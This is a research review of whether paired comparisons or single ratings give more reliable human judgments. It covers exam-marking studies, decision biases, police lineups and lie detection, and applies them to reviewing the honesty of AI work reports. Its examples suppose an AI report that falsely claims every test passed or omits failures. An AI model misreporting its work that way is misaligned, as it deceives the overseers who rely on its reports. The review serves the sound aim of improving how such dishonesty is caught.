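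Ranking did not make individual examiners more consistent. Their rankings correlated .59 on average with those of the principal examiner, compared with .57 for ordinary marking, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agreement between examiners was .52 for ranking and .53 for marking. Most of the examiners who ranked had not marked that paper before, which may have hidden a small advantage of ranking.

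The online pairs had a scale separation reliability of almost .9. This isn't comparable to the correlations in the .50s, because it is for a scale built from more than 20 judgments per answer, while the correlations are for single examiners. Holmes and colleagues therefore checked how well each method predicted the students' marks on another history paper. When all the judgments were included, the three methods did about equally well, with average correlations between .56 and .58.

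They then estimated what each method could achieve in less time, focusing on one question. About four comparisons per answer, or 10½ minutes of judging, predicted the other marks as well as one examiner's marks did. The researchers hadn't timed marking, so they assumed it took about as long as ranking, which was about 15 minutes per answer. Matching two examiners took 12½ minutes of comparing, compared with up to 30 minutes for double marking. These estimates favor comparing, but they depend on the assumed marking time, and the statistical model was close to breaking down with so few comparisons.

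### Is it the comparing or the counting?

Benton and Gallacher argued in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018) that comparative judgment works because it pools many quick judgments and analyzes them with a good statistical model. They used 150 English essays of about 500 words each, written by students taking GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds in England. Sixteen examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Another 17 examiners had marked every essay.

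To isolate the effect of comparing, Benton and Gallacher replaced each judge's comparisons with artificial ones based on one marker's marks, using a different marker for each judge. For example, if a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, the winner became whichever essay the marker had given the higher mark, with ties broken at random. They then fitted the same kind of model as before.

The artificial comparisons did as well as the real ones. Scores from the real comparisons correlated .572 with the students' English language coursework and .611 with their English literature results. For the artificial comparisons, the correlations were .562 and .650. Seeing two essays together apparently didn't improve the decisions, as signal detection theory predicts when an evaluator gets the same evidence either way.

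The real comparisons were much faster, however. Each took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, while marking took about 7 minutes per essay, a rough estimate based on what the markers reported. The artificial comparisons were no better, even though each required about 14 minutes of marking, four times as long as a real comparison.

Even so, marking was the more efficient method overall, because a mark contains more information than a win or a loss. Benton and Gallacher averaged two marks per essay after adjusting for how harsh each marker was and how widely their marks varied. This took 14 minutes per essay and gave correlations of .577 and .646. The real comparisons took 23.5 minutes per essay and gave slightly lower correlations. Only the judges who compared had experience of marking this exam paper, so the test should, if anything, have favored comparing.

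Some of the usual advantage of comparative judgment also comes from comparing it with unadjusted marks. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's harshness and spread of marks closed between a third and a half of the gap between one examiner's marks and the pooled comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model may matter less. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalyzed published studies and found that replacing the model with raw scores reduced reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases.

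Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, looked at individual decisions rather than pooled scores. For each pair of exam scripts that an examiner had compared, he noted which script had the higher original mark. He then tested whether the examiner's choice or the marks better matched the students' results in other parts of the same qualification. The marks did better in 16 of 20 datasets. In one English language exercise, the correlation was .66 for marks and .57 for comparisons. One exception was a geography dataset, where the correlation was .20 for marks and .47 for comparisons.

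Several of the 20 datasets come from the same exercises, so they are not 20 independent tests. Gill also didn't equalize the time spent on each method, so he was comparing quick choices with marks that examiners reached using a detailed mark scheme. His results count against the idea that people judge essays better whenever they see two at once, but a comparison could still be better than an equally quick rating.

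### A quick rating against a quick comparison

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested a quick rating. It simplified the usual GCSE mark scheme by removing the need to choose an exact mark within each level, which is slow and difficult. Examiners only chose a level for each of two criteria, from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. These scales have seven and five levels, close to the number of pitches that Miller's listeners could identify.

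Fifteen examiners took part, and the software timed them. Choosing levels took 3.1 minutes per essay, comparing a pair took 3.7 minutes, and standard marking took an estimated 8.9 minutes per essay. Each method had its own set of 150 essays, so that no one could save time by having already read an essay. "Predictive value" in the table is the correlation with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

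| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | .63 | .62 |
| Levels only | 2 | 104 | .78 | .68 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | .38 | .61 |
| Standard marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | .60 to .64 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | .84 | .71 |
| Pairs | 6 | 183 | .58 | .66 |
| Levels only | 5 | 261 | .90 | .73 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | .75 | .71 |
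| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | .87 | .74 |

For the same amount of time, the quick ratings were more reliable and predictive than the comparisons. Three ratings per essay predicted the other marks as well as ten comparisons did, and took about half the time. Both three ratings and the full set of comparisons did significantly better than one standard mark.

The advantage of ratings over paired comparison is less certain, because the two methods' predictive value did not differ statistically significantly and the researchers had to calculate reliability differently for each. Marking the other exam in the standard way might also have favored ratings, but in a follow-up, scoring that exam by paired comparison did not change how well the paired comparisons predicted it. At the least, paired comparison showed no advantage per hour of work.

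This differs from the Ofqual result, where paired comparison took less time than double marking. Ofqual compared it with slow, detailed marking, and assumed how long that marking took rather than measuring it, whereas Walland and Benton compared it with a quick rating. An organization with limited time for checking AI work reports would need a test like Walland and Benton's, but one that compares pairs with several quick ratings of each report.

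### Short answers and single words

Comparing does better on shorter texts. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers scored students' short answers. They agreed with the researchers' verdicts 73% of the time when they put each answer into a category, and 86% of the time when they compared the same answers with one another. Agreement between workers rose from .66 to .80, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

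Some of this gain would occur even if comparing did not improve the workers' judgment of each answer. If there had been only two equally common categories, the basic model of forced choice would predict a rise from 73% to about 81%. The remaining five points might reflect better judgment, or pairs that were unusually easy to tell apart.

Researchers often use best–worst scaling to label text for training language software. An annotator sees four items and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with a rating scale in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), using both to score words and short phrases by how positive or negative they were. With the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling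 gave more reliable scores.

This is one of the better results for comparison because both methods got the same number of annotations. But each best–worst annotation covered four items, while each rating covered one. The extra items add little reading time when they are words, but four work reports take about four times as long to read as one, so the advantage may not carry over to honesty reviews.

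### How choosing close pairs inflates reliability

Some of the highest reliability figures come from adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier results to match essays that seem about equally good. This is meant to save effort, because judges learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays this way, with a reported reliability of .97. Holmes and colleagues report that the resulting scores correlated only .63 with ordinary marks.

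Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain why such figures can be too high. Suppose the software pairs two strong essays of almost equal quality. One has to win, and the model then gives it a very high score because it beat a strong opponent. If judges compared the two many times, the wins would even out. With only a few comparisons, the top scores end up too high and the bottom scores too low.

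This stretches the scale, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays. In the earlier example, with a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.4, doubling the spread would raise the variance to 16. If the error stayed the same, reliability would rise from .90 to .975 without any improvement in the judging.

A separate set of examiners had also compared the 150 essays in Benton and Gallacher's study, using adaptive pairing. The uncorrected adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.60, compared with 1.52 when all the available comparisons were combined. Scale separation reliability was .97 for adaptive pairing and .72 for random pairing. Yet the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results slightly worse, with correlations of .512 and .578 instead of .572 and .611.

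The problem appears widespread. Among the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues collected, scale separation averaged .92 in the 19 with adaptive pairing and .85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of comparisons per item. Hamilton and Tawn found that a different statistical correction removes much of the stretching, so adaptive pairing may still be useful for saving time. But its reliability figures need correcting before anyone uses them to argue that comparing is better than rating.

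### Does agreement make a ranking valid?

Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of comparative judgment, has argued that if many judges agree that one piece of work is more creative than another, there could hardly be better evidence of validity. His argument may be reasonable for creativity, which has no obvious definition beyond what experts recognize as creative. It is much less convincing for dishonesty, because whether a model represented its claim as false doesn't depend on what a panel thinks.

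In standard test theory, scores can't correlate with any outside measure by more than the square root of their reliability. A reliability of .90 therefore allows a correlation of up to .95 with honesty, but doesn't guarantee any correlation. Walland and Benton also had examiners rank essays in packs of ten, which had the highest reliability in their study, at .92. Its predictive value was only .64, lower than that of six paired comparisons per essay, which had a reliability of .58. This may be partly because ordinary marks also predicted less well for the ranked essays.

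Benton and Gallacher checked whether the comparisons and the marks measured the same thing. The two sets of scores correlated at .80, close to the maximum of .85 that the reliability of the comparisons allowed. Judges who compared essays were also no more influenced by length than those who marked them. But these judges were trained examiners using familiar standards. Benton and Gallacher cite an older study of videoed speaking tests in which candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities influenced the judges who compared them.

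*Howzat?* (2024) shows that judges can agree without reading everything. Experts compared hints for beginner programmers, some written by people and some by AI. Reliability was between .60 and .76 on the four tasks, but the judges decided so quickly that they probably hadn't read most of the hints in full, so they must have relied partly on what they could notice at a glance. Evaluators who skimmed two work reports might agree that the tidier one was more honest, and all miss a false claim about the tests halfway down.

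## What errors does comparing introduce in human judgment?

When people compare options, they give extra weight to the differences between them, even unimportant ones, and they tend to name a winner even when no option deserves it. People who rate one option at a time avoid some of these errors, but their scores depend on personal habits and on what they saw just before. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with products, job candidates, gambles and faces. It shows which errors to look for in honesty reviews, but not how common they would be.

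### When preferences reverse

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. A later review, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, gives the average offers:

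| | More experience | Better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw one candidate could tell that 4.9 out of 5 was excellent, but most had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Those who saw both could tell that 70 was far more than 10. Hsee argues that people mostly ignore an attribute when they can't tell good values from bad ones, and that a comparison leads them to give it more weight.

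In one experiment, students valued two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. They offered more for the low-distortion player when they saw both, but more for the larger one when they saw only one. This reversal disappeared in a different group, who were also told that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw one player or both. A rater who knows the best and worst values can therefore get some of the benefit of a comparison while judging a single item.

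The shift has replicated better than the full reversal. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study with 896 people. Those who saw only one candidate offered 0.46 standard deviations more when that candidate was the one with good grades. Those who saw both made nearly equal offers, so comparing the candidates closed most of the gap but did not put the experienced one ahead. The experienced candidate's lead in the original study was small enough to be chance. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* did find a full reversal. People who saw two students selling candy toward a goal were more likely to buy from the one farther from it (5.90 against 4.73), while people who saw only one student were more likely to buy if that student was closer to the goal (5.78 against 5.33).

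### Exposing an omission or magnifying a trifle

A comparison can help people notice what a description leaves out. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) showed 83 students an advertisement that praised three features of a car. Students who saw only this car rated it 1.29 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4. Students who also saw a second car, praised for six other features, rated the first one 0.66. When listing important features, the students who saw both cars named features missing from the first car's advertisement about as often as those in it, while the students who saw one car listed the advertised features more often.

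The second car may also have made the first look worse by being better, but a further experiment produced a similar drop without a second car. Students who first considered how much each of nine features mattered rated the car 0.31, compared with 1.65 for students who considered only the three advertised features. If this carries over to work reports, an evaluator could notice that "38 tests passed" leaves out the number of failures by reading a fuller report beside it, or by starting with a list of what a report should cover.

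Comparing can also correct a clear mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. The larger set included everything in the smaller one, and people who saw both preferred the larger set. A similar mistake could hurt honest agents. When each report is read alone, one that lists 31 finished steps and two failures may look worse than one that lists 24 finished steps and no failures.

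Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three studies from the 1998 paper. The mistake in separate judgments appeared in all three, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, according to a conference summary, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). The evidence that comparison corrects this mistake was weaker.

Comparison can also make small differences look large. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked students to imagine they had sold copies of their own poetry book and to rate how happy they would feel from 1 to 9.

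| Copies sold | Each number judged alone | All judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.14 | 3.34 |
| 160 | 7.57 | 6.26 |
| 240 | 7.86 | 8.54 |

The gap between selling 80 and 240 copies grew from 0.7 to 5.2 points. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) reproduced this result with 824 people in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, but could not reproduce a second experiment from the original paper. An evaluator who compares two honest reports might likewise see a slight difference in tone as a large difference in honesty.

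People can also give a serious flaw less weight when they compare options. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to favor the candidate with the clean record when they judge each alone, and the one who would create more jobs when they see both. Hsee and Zhang cite a related finding by Willemsen and Keren that negative features counted for more in separate judgments.

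Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that such reversals don't show whether either way of judging is reliable. Comparing clearly gives the right answer for the dinnerware, but whether it does for the candidates depends on the question. A voter may reasonably care more about jobs, but someone judging integrity should not. If evaluators compare two reports for overall quality, a more useful report could beat a more honest one in the same way.

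The order in which people learn about two options also affects how they compare them. In *Predecisional distortion of product information*, people learned about two brands one attribute at a time and interpreted later information as favoring whichever brand they already preferred. An evaluator who reads two long reports section by section could excuse a false claim in the one with the better opening.

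### How a third option changes the choice

In consumer research, the attraction effect occurs when an inferior option, or decoy, increases the share of people who choose the option it most resembles. The same effect could mislead evaluators who rank three or more AI responses. Suppose one report admits two test failures and a second, more polished report falsely claims that every test passed. Adding a clumsy version of the false report might make the polished one look better.

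The effect is strong in some experiments and absent in others. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered 507 people a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516. When they added a 23% chance of winning $507, the share choosing the $516 gamble rose from 14% to 28%. But when they showed the chances as shaded areas on a wheel instead of numbers, adding the third gamble barely changed the share, from 24% to 26%. A second experiment with 791 people found the same pattern.

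Nineteen studies used more natural choices, such as drinks to taste and hotel rooms in photographs, and none showed an attraction effect. In one, adding a decoy called "Duck Fart Spring Water" lowered rather than raised the share of people choosing another spring water, from 70% to 52%. Defenders of the effect reply that it appears only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. On this evidence, decoys are a greater risk when evaluators compare tables of figures, such as tests passed and files checked, than when they read reports in prose.

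People also tend to favor middle options, a tendency called the compromise effect. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion (2016)* combined 142 experimental results and found the effect robust, though its strength varied greatly with experimental design. If one report admits both test failures, another admits one and a third admits none, raters might favor the half-true report because it looks moderate.

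It probably matters less whether evaluators pick the better option or reject the worse one. *Accentuation and compatibility* tested the psychologist Eldar Shafir's 1993 proposal that people look for strengths when choosing and for flaws when rejecting. It repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people and found an average effect of almost exactly zero.

### Can comparisons go in circles?

Someone who finds report A more honest than B, and B more honest than C, should also find A more honest than C. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published evidence that people sometimes break this rule, called transitivity. Across his five gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and people often chose the larger prize. Between the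 first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and some people switched to the better chance, which made their choices violate transitivity.

Later analyses suggest that such circles are rarer than they first appeared. Tversky had selected eight people from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to such circles, and concluded that six of them had intransitive preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed his data in 1985 and found a statistically clear violation of transitivity in only one person. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that new data were largely consistent with preferences that are transitive at any moment but change over time.

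Evaluators could still create a circle if each report in a series were slightly smoother and slightly less candid than the one before. They might overlook each small loss of candor and choose the smoother report, but notice the total loss when comparing the first report with the last, and choose the first. Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent this circle, because each report would need a higher score than the one before it, and the first would need a higher score than the last. Fitting the model would still produce scores, so researchers have to look for circles in the original choices.

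### Eyewitnesses and the missing culprit

Police lineups show what people do when the right answer may not be among the options. A lineup usually contains one suspect and at least five fillers, people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness sees all the faces together in a simultaneous lineup, but in a sequential lineup sees them one at a time and decides on each before seeing the next.

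Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential lineup, which shows witnesses one face at a time, in 1985. They worried that witnesses who see all the faces together choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is absent. In their experiment with a staged theft, the sequential lineup reduced false identifications of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, while correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%. The ratio of correct to false identifications rose from 1.3 to 2.9.

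For years, researchers used the ratio of correct to false identifications to argue for sequential lineups. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that this ratio mixes the ability to recognize the culprit with the willingness to choose anyone. In the simple case of judging one face with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, a witness with a threshold at the midpoint identifies 69.1% of culprits and 30.9% of innocent suspects, a ratio of 2.2. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers these rates to 30.9% and 6.7%, which doubles the ratio to 4.6 even though the witness's memory is no better.

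Researchers then turned to ROC analysis, which plots correct against false identifications at every level of confidence, much like the curve behind AUC. These studies have found either that simultaneous lineups are better than sequential ones or that there is no difference. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reports d′ values of 1.96 for simultaneous and 1.69 for sequential lineups in an experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 people. In a study of 348 real police lineups in Houston, the values were 2.93 and 2.03. The Houston values are estimates from a statistical model, because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty.

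The rules of a lineup can also affect its ROC curve. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* simulated sequential lineups that end as soon as the witness picks someone. A witness with a very low threshold picks the first face, so they find the culprit only one time in six, however good their memory is. Neither study that Wixted and Mickes analyzed ended the lineup at the first pick, so this rule can't explain their results.

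One explanation for the advantage of simultaneous lineups is that witnesses who see all the faces together can tell which features the faces share. If every man in the lineup has a beard, the beard doesn't help the witness identify the culprit. Lindsay and Wells's argument leaves out this benefit of comparing.

Their worry about absent culprits was still justified. The counts from the experiment by Ayala and colleagues give these percentages:

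| Witness's decision | Simultaneous, culprit present | Simultaneous, culprit absent | Sequential, culprit present | Sequential, culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 64% | – | 56% | – |
| Picked someone innocent | 15% | 40% | 19% | 42% |
| Picked no one | 20% | 60% | 25% | 58% |

About four in ten witnesses picked an innocent person when the culprit was absent, although they had been told he might be. Showing the faces one at a time did not help. Confidence was more informative. In simultaneous lineups, only 4% of witnesses made a highly confident pick when the culprit was absent, while 30% confidently picked the culprit when he was there.

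When both responses in a pair are honest, a forced choice still requires the evaluator to accuse one of them of dishonesty, whereas a witness viewing a police lineup without the culprit can decline to pick anyone.

*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* reports that simultaneous lineups, which show the suspect and fillers together, outperform showups, which show only the suspect. A showup resembles an absolute rating, in which the rater judges one response alone. Researchers disagree about whether lineups help witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones or the fillers just draw some mistaken picks away from innocent suspects. Picking a filler does little harm because the police already know that the filler is innocent. A paired honesty review often lacks this safeguard because the honesty of the other response is also unknown, so a mistaken pick can count against an honest response.

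The wording of the question may affect whether people compare both items. Jou and colleagues found that people asked to pick the previously seen word from a pair sometimes chose the left one as soon as they recognized it, without fully considering the other. This bias disappeared when people judged which item had more or less of some attribute. An evaluator asked "Which of these is the lie?" might therefore stop at the first suspicious response, while one asked "Which is more misleading?" might be more likely to compare both.

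### What forced-choice personality tests can't measure

Employers sometimes use forced choice to make personality tests harder to fake. On an ordinary rating scale, an applicant can strongly agree with both "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure." A forced-choice test makes the applicant pick the statement that fits better. If both are equally flattering, neither is obviously the better answer. Cao and Drasgow's 2019 meta-analysis found that applicants still inflate their scores on such tests, but only slightly.

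The traditional way of scoring these tests gives a point to the trait behind each chosen statement. If a test has 60 pairs and covers five traits, everyone gets a total of 60 points, an average of 12 per trait. Someone who is very diligent and fairly calm can get the same scores as someone who is a little diligent and hardly calm. The scores show which traits are strongest within one person but not whether one person is more diligent than another. They also create false relationships between traits, because a point given to one trait can't go to another. If the five scores vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, whatever the people are like.

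Brown and Maydeu-Olivares introduced a model in 2011 that can recover differences between people from their choices between statements. It builds on Thurstone's law and estimates how strongly each statement reflects its trait. Suppose a person's diligence is D and their calmness is C, both measured relative to the population average. In a simple case, a choice between "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure" depends on D − C. If the second statement is "I panic easily", which counts against calmness, the choice depends on D + C. If many choices indicate that D − C is 1 and D + C is 5, then D is 3 and C is 2.

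Pairs that include a statement like "I panic easily" provide extra information, but they are easier to fake because few applicants would choose that statement. Simulations by Bürkner, Schulte and Holling in 2019 showed that without such pairs, the model often estimates people's trait levels poorly unless the test covers many traits. The model's zero is also the population average, so it does not supply the fixed zero that paired comparisons lack.

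When an honesty review compares only responses from the same model, an honest model and a dishonest one can receive identical sets of ranks. Traditional scoring has the same problem.

### Errors that come with rating

Ratings allow comparisons between models only if evaluators use the scale in the same way. One person's 5 may be another's 3, and some people avoid the ends of the scale while others mostly use them. Researchers can correct for an evaluator's harshness when that person rates many responses, as Benton and Gallacher did with exam markers, but not when the person gives only one rating.

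Ratings also bunch together when people lack a point of reference. Hsee and colleagues describe two applicants who score 610 and 590 on a business school entrance test. Someone who knows nothing about the test will probably give both a middling rating. Both scores look good if the average is known to be 500, but only the first does if it is known to be 600, and the second looks bad. In the poetry experiment, the ratings bunched near the top because any sales at all seemed like good news. Evaluators who know only that most reports are honest might similarly give nearly all of them a 6.

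A rating also depends on the other items in the set. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* discusses a standard account of this, Allen Parducci's range-frequency model. In a simple version, a rating is the average of the item's position between the lowest and highest values in the set, expressed as a fraction, and the share of items that rank below it. Suppose suspicion in a set of reports runs from 0 to 10. A report at 4 has a position of 0.4. If 80% of the reports are less suspicious, the average is 0.6, and the report is rated 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If only 20% are less suspicious, the average is 0.3, and the same report is rated 2.8.

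Standards can drift as the mix of responses changes. In experiments published by Levari and colleagues in 2018, people judged whether dots were blue and whether research proposals were unethical. As clear examples became rarer, people began to flag dots and proposals they had earlier let through. Landy describes the opposite adjustment, in which people become less willing to report something as it becomes rarer. An honesty reviewer's standard could therefore drift in either direction as a model improves.

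Numerical answers are also susceptible to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. In 1974, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people spun a rigged wheel and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In 2014, the Many Labs project replicated several other anchoring effects at many sites. Evaluators who see a colleague's score before giving their own may be anchored in the same way.

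The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone influences judgments of their separate qualities. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating, although his accent was the same in both. Similarly, a rater could give a report a high honesty score because it is friendly and well organized.

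## Does comparing statements help people detect lies?

People seem to detect lies slightly better when they have already seen the speaker, though not in every experiment. Researchers have hardly tested the simplest comparison, which is to show people a lie and a truth and ask which is the lie. Lie-detection experiments measure dishonesty, unlike the research on exams and consumer choices. The researchers know which statements are lies because they asked the speakers to lie.

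### How well people judge a single statement

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who each spoke for just under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies. The judges had no special training and nothing to check the statements against.

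On average, people judging whether statements were lies were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of 292 groups averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but Bond and DePaulo think chance most likely explains the occasional high scores. Police officers, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

People correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. They called about 57% of all statements truthful, although usually only half were, a tendency known as truth bias. The average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, meaning the typical lie looked more suspicious than the typical truth by only about a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise in the evaluator's judgments. If truths have an average suspicion of 0, the best threshold for calling a statement a lie is 0.12 when truths and lies are equally common. People behaved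 as if they used a threshold of about 0.29, so they missed more than half the lies.

Truth bias lowers accuracy only slightly when half the statements are lies. At this sensitivity, the best possible threshold gives 54.8% accuracy, and people scored 54.5% in the experiments that reported truths and lies separately. The bias matters more when the mix is uneven. Bond and DePaulo estimate that people would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies, and 48% where almost everyone does.

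Forced choice removes this bias. If people reached the 56.7% accuracy that the basic model predicts, they would catch 56.7% of lies, up from 47% with single verdicts. But they would also accuse 43% of truthful speakers, up from 39%. Their accusations would be correct about 57% of the time instead of 55%, so most of the extra lies caught would come from making more accusations.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because that implies the speaker is a liar, a serious charge. The psychologist Chris Street argues instead that people make informed guesses. When a statement contains few useful clues, they rely on what they know about the situation, including that most people tell the truth most of the time.

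### Yes-or-no verdicts and rating scales

Lie-detection researchers often use "forced choice" to mean a yes-or-no verdict, because the evaluator has to answer "lie" or "truth". That is an absolute rating in this report's terms.

Bond and DePaulo found that the gap between truths and lies was slightly larger for yes-or-no verdicts (0.41 standard deviations) than for rating scales (0.34). In theory, graded ratings should separate lies from truths at least as well, because yes-or-no verdicts discard information. The two figures come from different experiments with different speakers. They also aren't values of d′, because the standard deviation often measured how much the judges differed from one another.

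The gap between ratings of truths and lies can look much larger or smaller depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. Englert and Schweizer (2020), in *Are You Telling the Truth?*, filmed 14 amateur soccer players answering a referee's questions about who had touched the ball last. Each player told the truth in one clip and lied in the other. In two experiments, a total of 117 people rated all 28 clips from 1 (not at all true) to 10 (totally true). Truths averaged 5.81 and lies 5.28. That gap is about 0.55 standard deviations when divided by the standard deviation of people's average ratings, but only 0.2 when divided by the standard deviation of different people's ratings of the same clip, which was about 2.6 points.

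Some researchers had claimed that people detect lies well when they can rate honesty on a scale. Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010) tested this with 140 people in *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling* and called the advantage "largely illusory". People did slightly better than chance and showed a truth bias both when they chose between truth and lie and when they used a scale. The researchers attributed the remaining difference to the measures' different variances.

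In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people to judge eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. After each account, people rated its credibility from 1 to 10 and then chose "truthful" or "deceptive". They correctly identified 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, overall no better than guessing. The ratings were no more useful, averaging 5.95 for truths and 6.05 for lies, since a finer scale can't help much if people cannot tell the statements apart.

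### What happens when people can say "unsure"

*Are You Hiding Something From Me?* (Street and Richardson, 2014) tested whether truth bias comes from making people choose between "lie" and "truth" when they don't know. The researchers recruited speakers on the street near a London film studio. An "assistant" asked each speaker, as a favor, to describe one country they had visited and to invent a story about one they hadn't. The speakers then talked to a "director" who they thought didn't know about the request. Of the 79 students who judged the videos, 39 had to answer "lie" or "truth" and 40 could also say "unsure".

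The students who could say "unsure" did so 17% of the time. They gave fewer "lie" verdicts than the students without that option (33% vs. 46%) but almost as many "truth" verdicts (50% vs. 54%), so truth bias was higher among their firm verdicts. Accuracy was 0.62 in both groups, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The students seem to have used "unsure" mainly to avoid accusing someone. If they had saved it for the cases they would have gotten wrong, their remaining verdicts should have been more accurate. Street and Richardson report that "unsure" was more common for lies (39%) than for truths (26%), but those figures don't fit the overall rate of 17%. A tie option in a paired honesty review might similarly reduce accusations without making the remaining ones more reliable.

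### Does it help to have seen the speaker before?

Bond and DePaulo found 21 controlled comparisons between people who had seen a speaker before and people who had not. Earlier exposure raised accuracy from 52.26% to 55.91%. Assuming both groups used the best threshold, sensitivity rose from about 0.11 to 0.30, a large relative improvement. People who had seen the speaker before were still wrong 44% of the time.

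The benefit was smaller in the wider literature. Across all the experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy was 54.2% when people had seen the speaker before and 53.4% when they had not. People who had seen the speaker before were also slightly more likely to call a statement truthful.

Bond and DePaulo defined exposure broadly for this wider analysis. They included 38 groups that had seen the speaker beforehand, 28 that had judged the same speaker at least eight times, and four that had made a forced choice between a lie and a truth from the same speaker. The whole meta-analysis covered 384 groups, and Bond and DePaulo did not report accuracy separately for the four forced-choice groups. The 55.91% figure is therefore not an estimate of forced-choice accuracy.

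The later experiments described here don't fill this gap, and two of them prevented people from comparing a speaker's lie with the same speaker's truth. Street and Richardson divided their videos so that no student saw the same speaker twice, and Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer showed each person eight different speakers. This keeps the judgments separate, but it means researchers have learned much more about how people judge single statements than about how they judge pairs.

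### Comparing two speakers or one speaker with himself

In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, on differences between individuals. They found that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. After correction for chance, the standard deviation in the share of lies detected was less than one percentage point. People differ more in how readily they believe others. Speakers also differ in how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying, and this affected verdicts more than any other individual difference.

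The soccer clips show how strong this effect can be. One player's lie got an average rating of 6.35, higher than the truths told by ten of the other 13 players. Another player's truth got only 3.56, lower than all 14 lies. Players who seemed more believable when telling the truth also tended to seem more believable when lying, with a correlation of 0.77 between their average ratings for truths and lies.

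If the evaluator compares a lie by one speaker with a truth by another, the answer may depend mostly on which speaker seems more honest. When both statements come from the same speaker, that speaker's general credibility affects both and cancels out. If general credibility accounts for half the noise, the formula for shared noise gives 59.5% accuracy instead of 56.7%.

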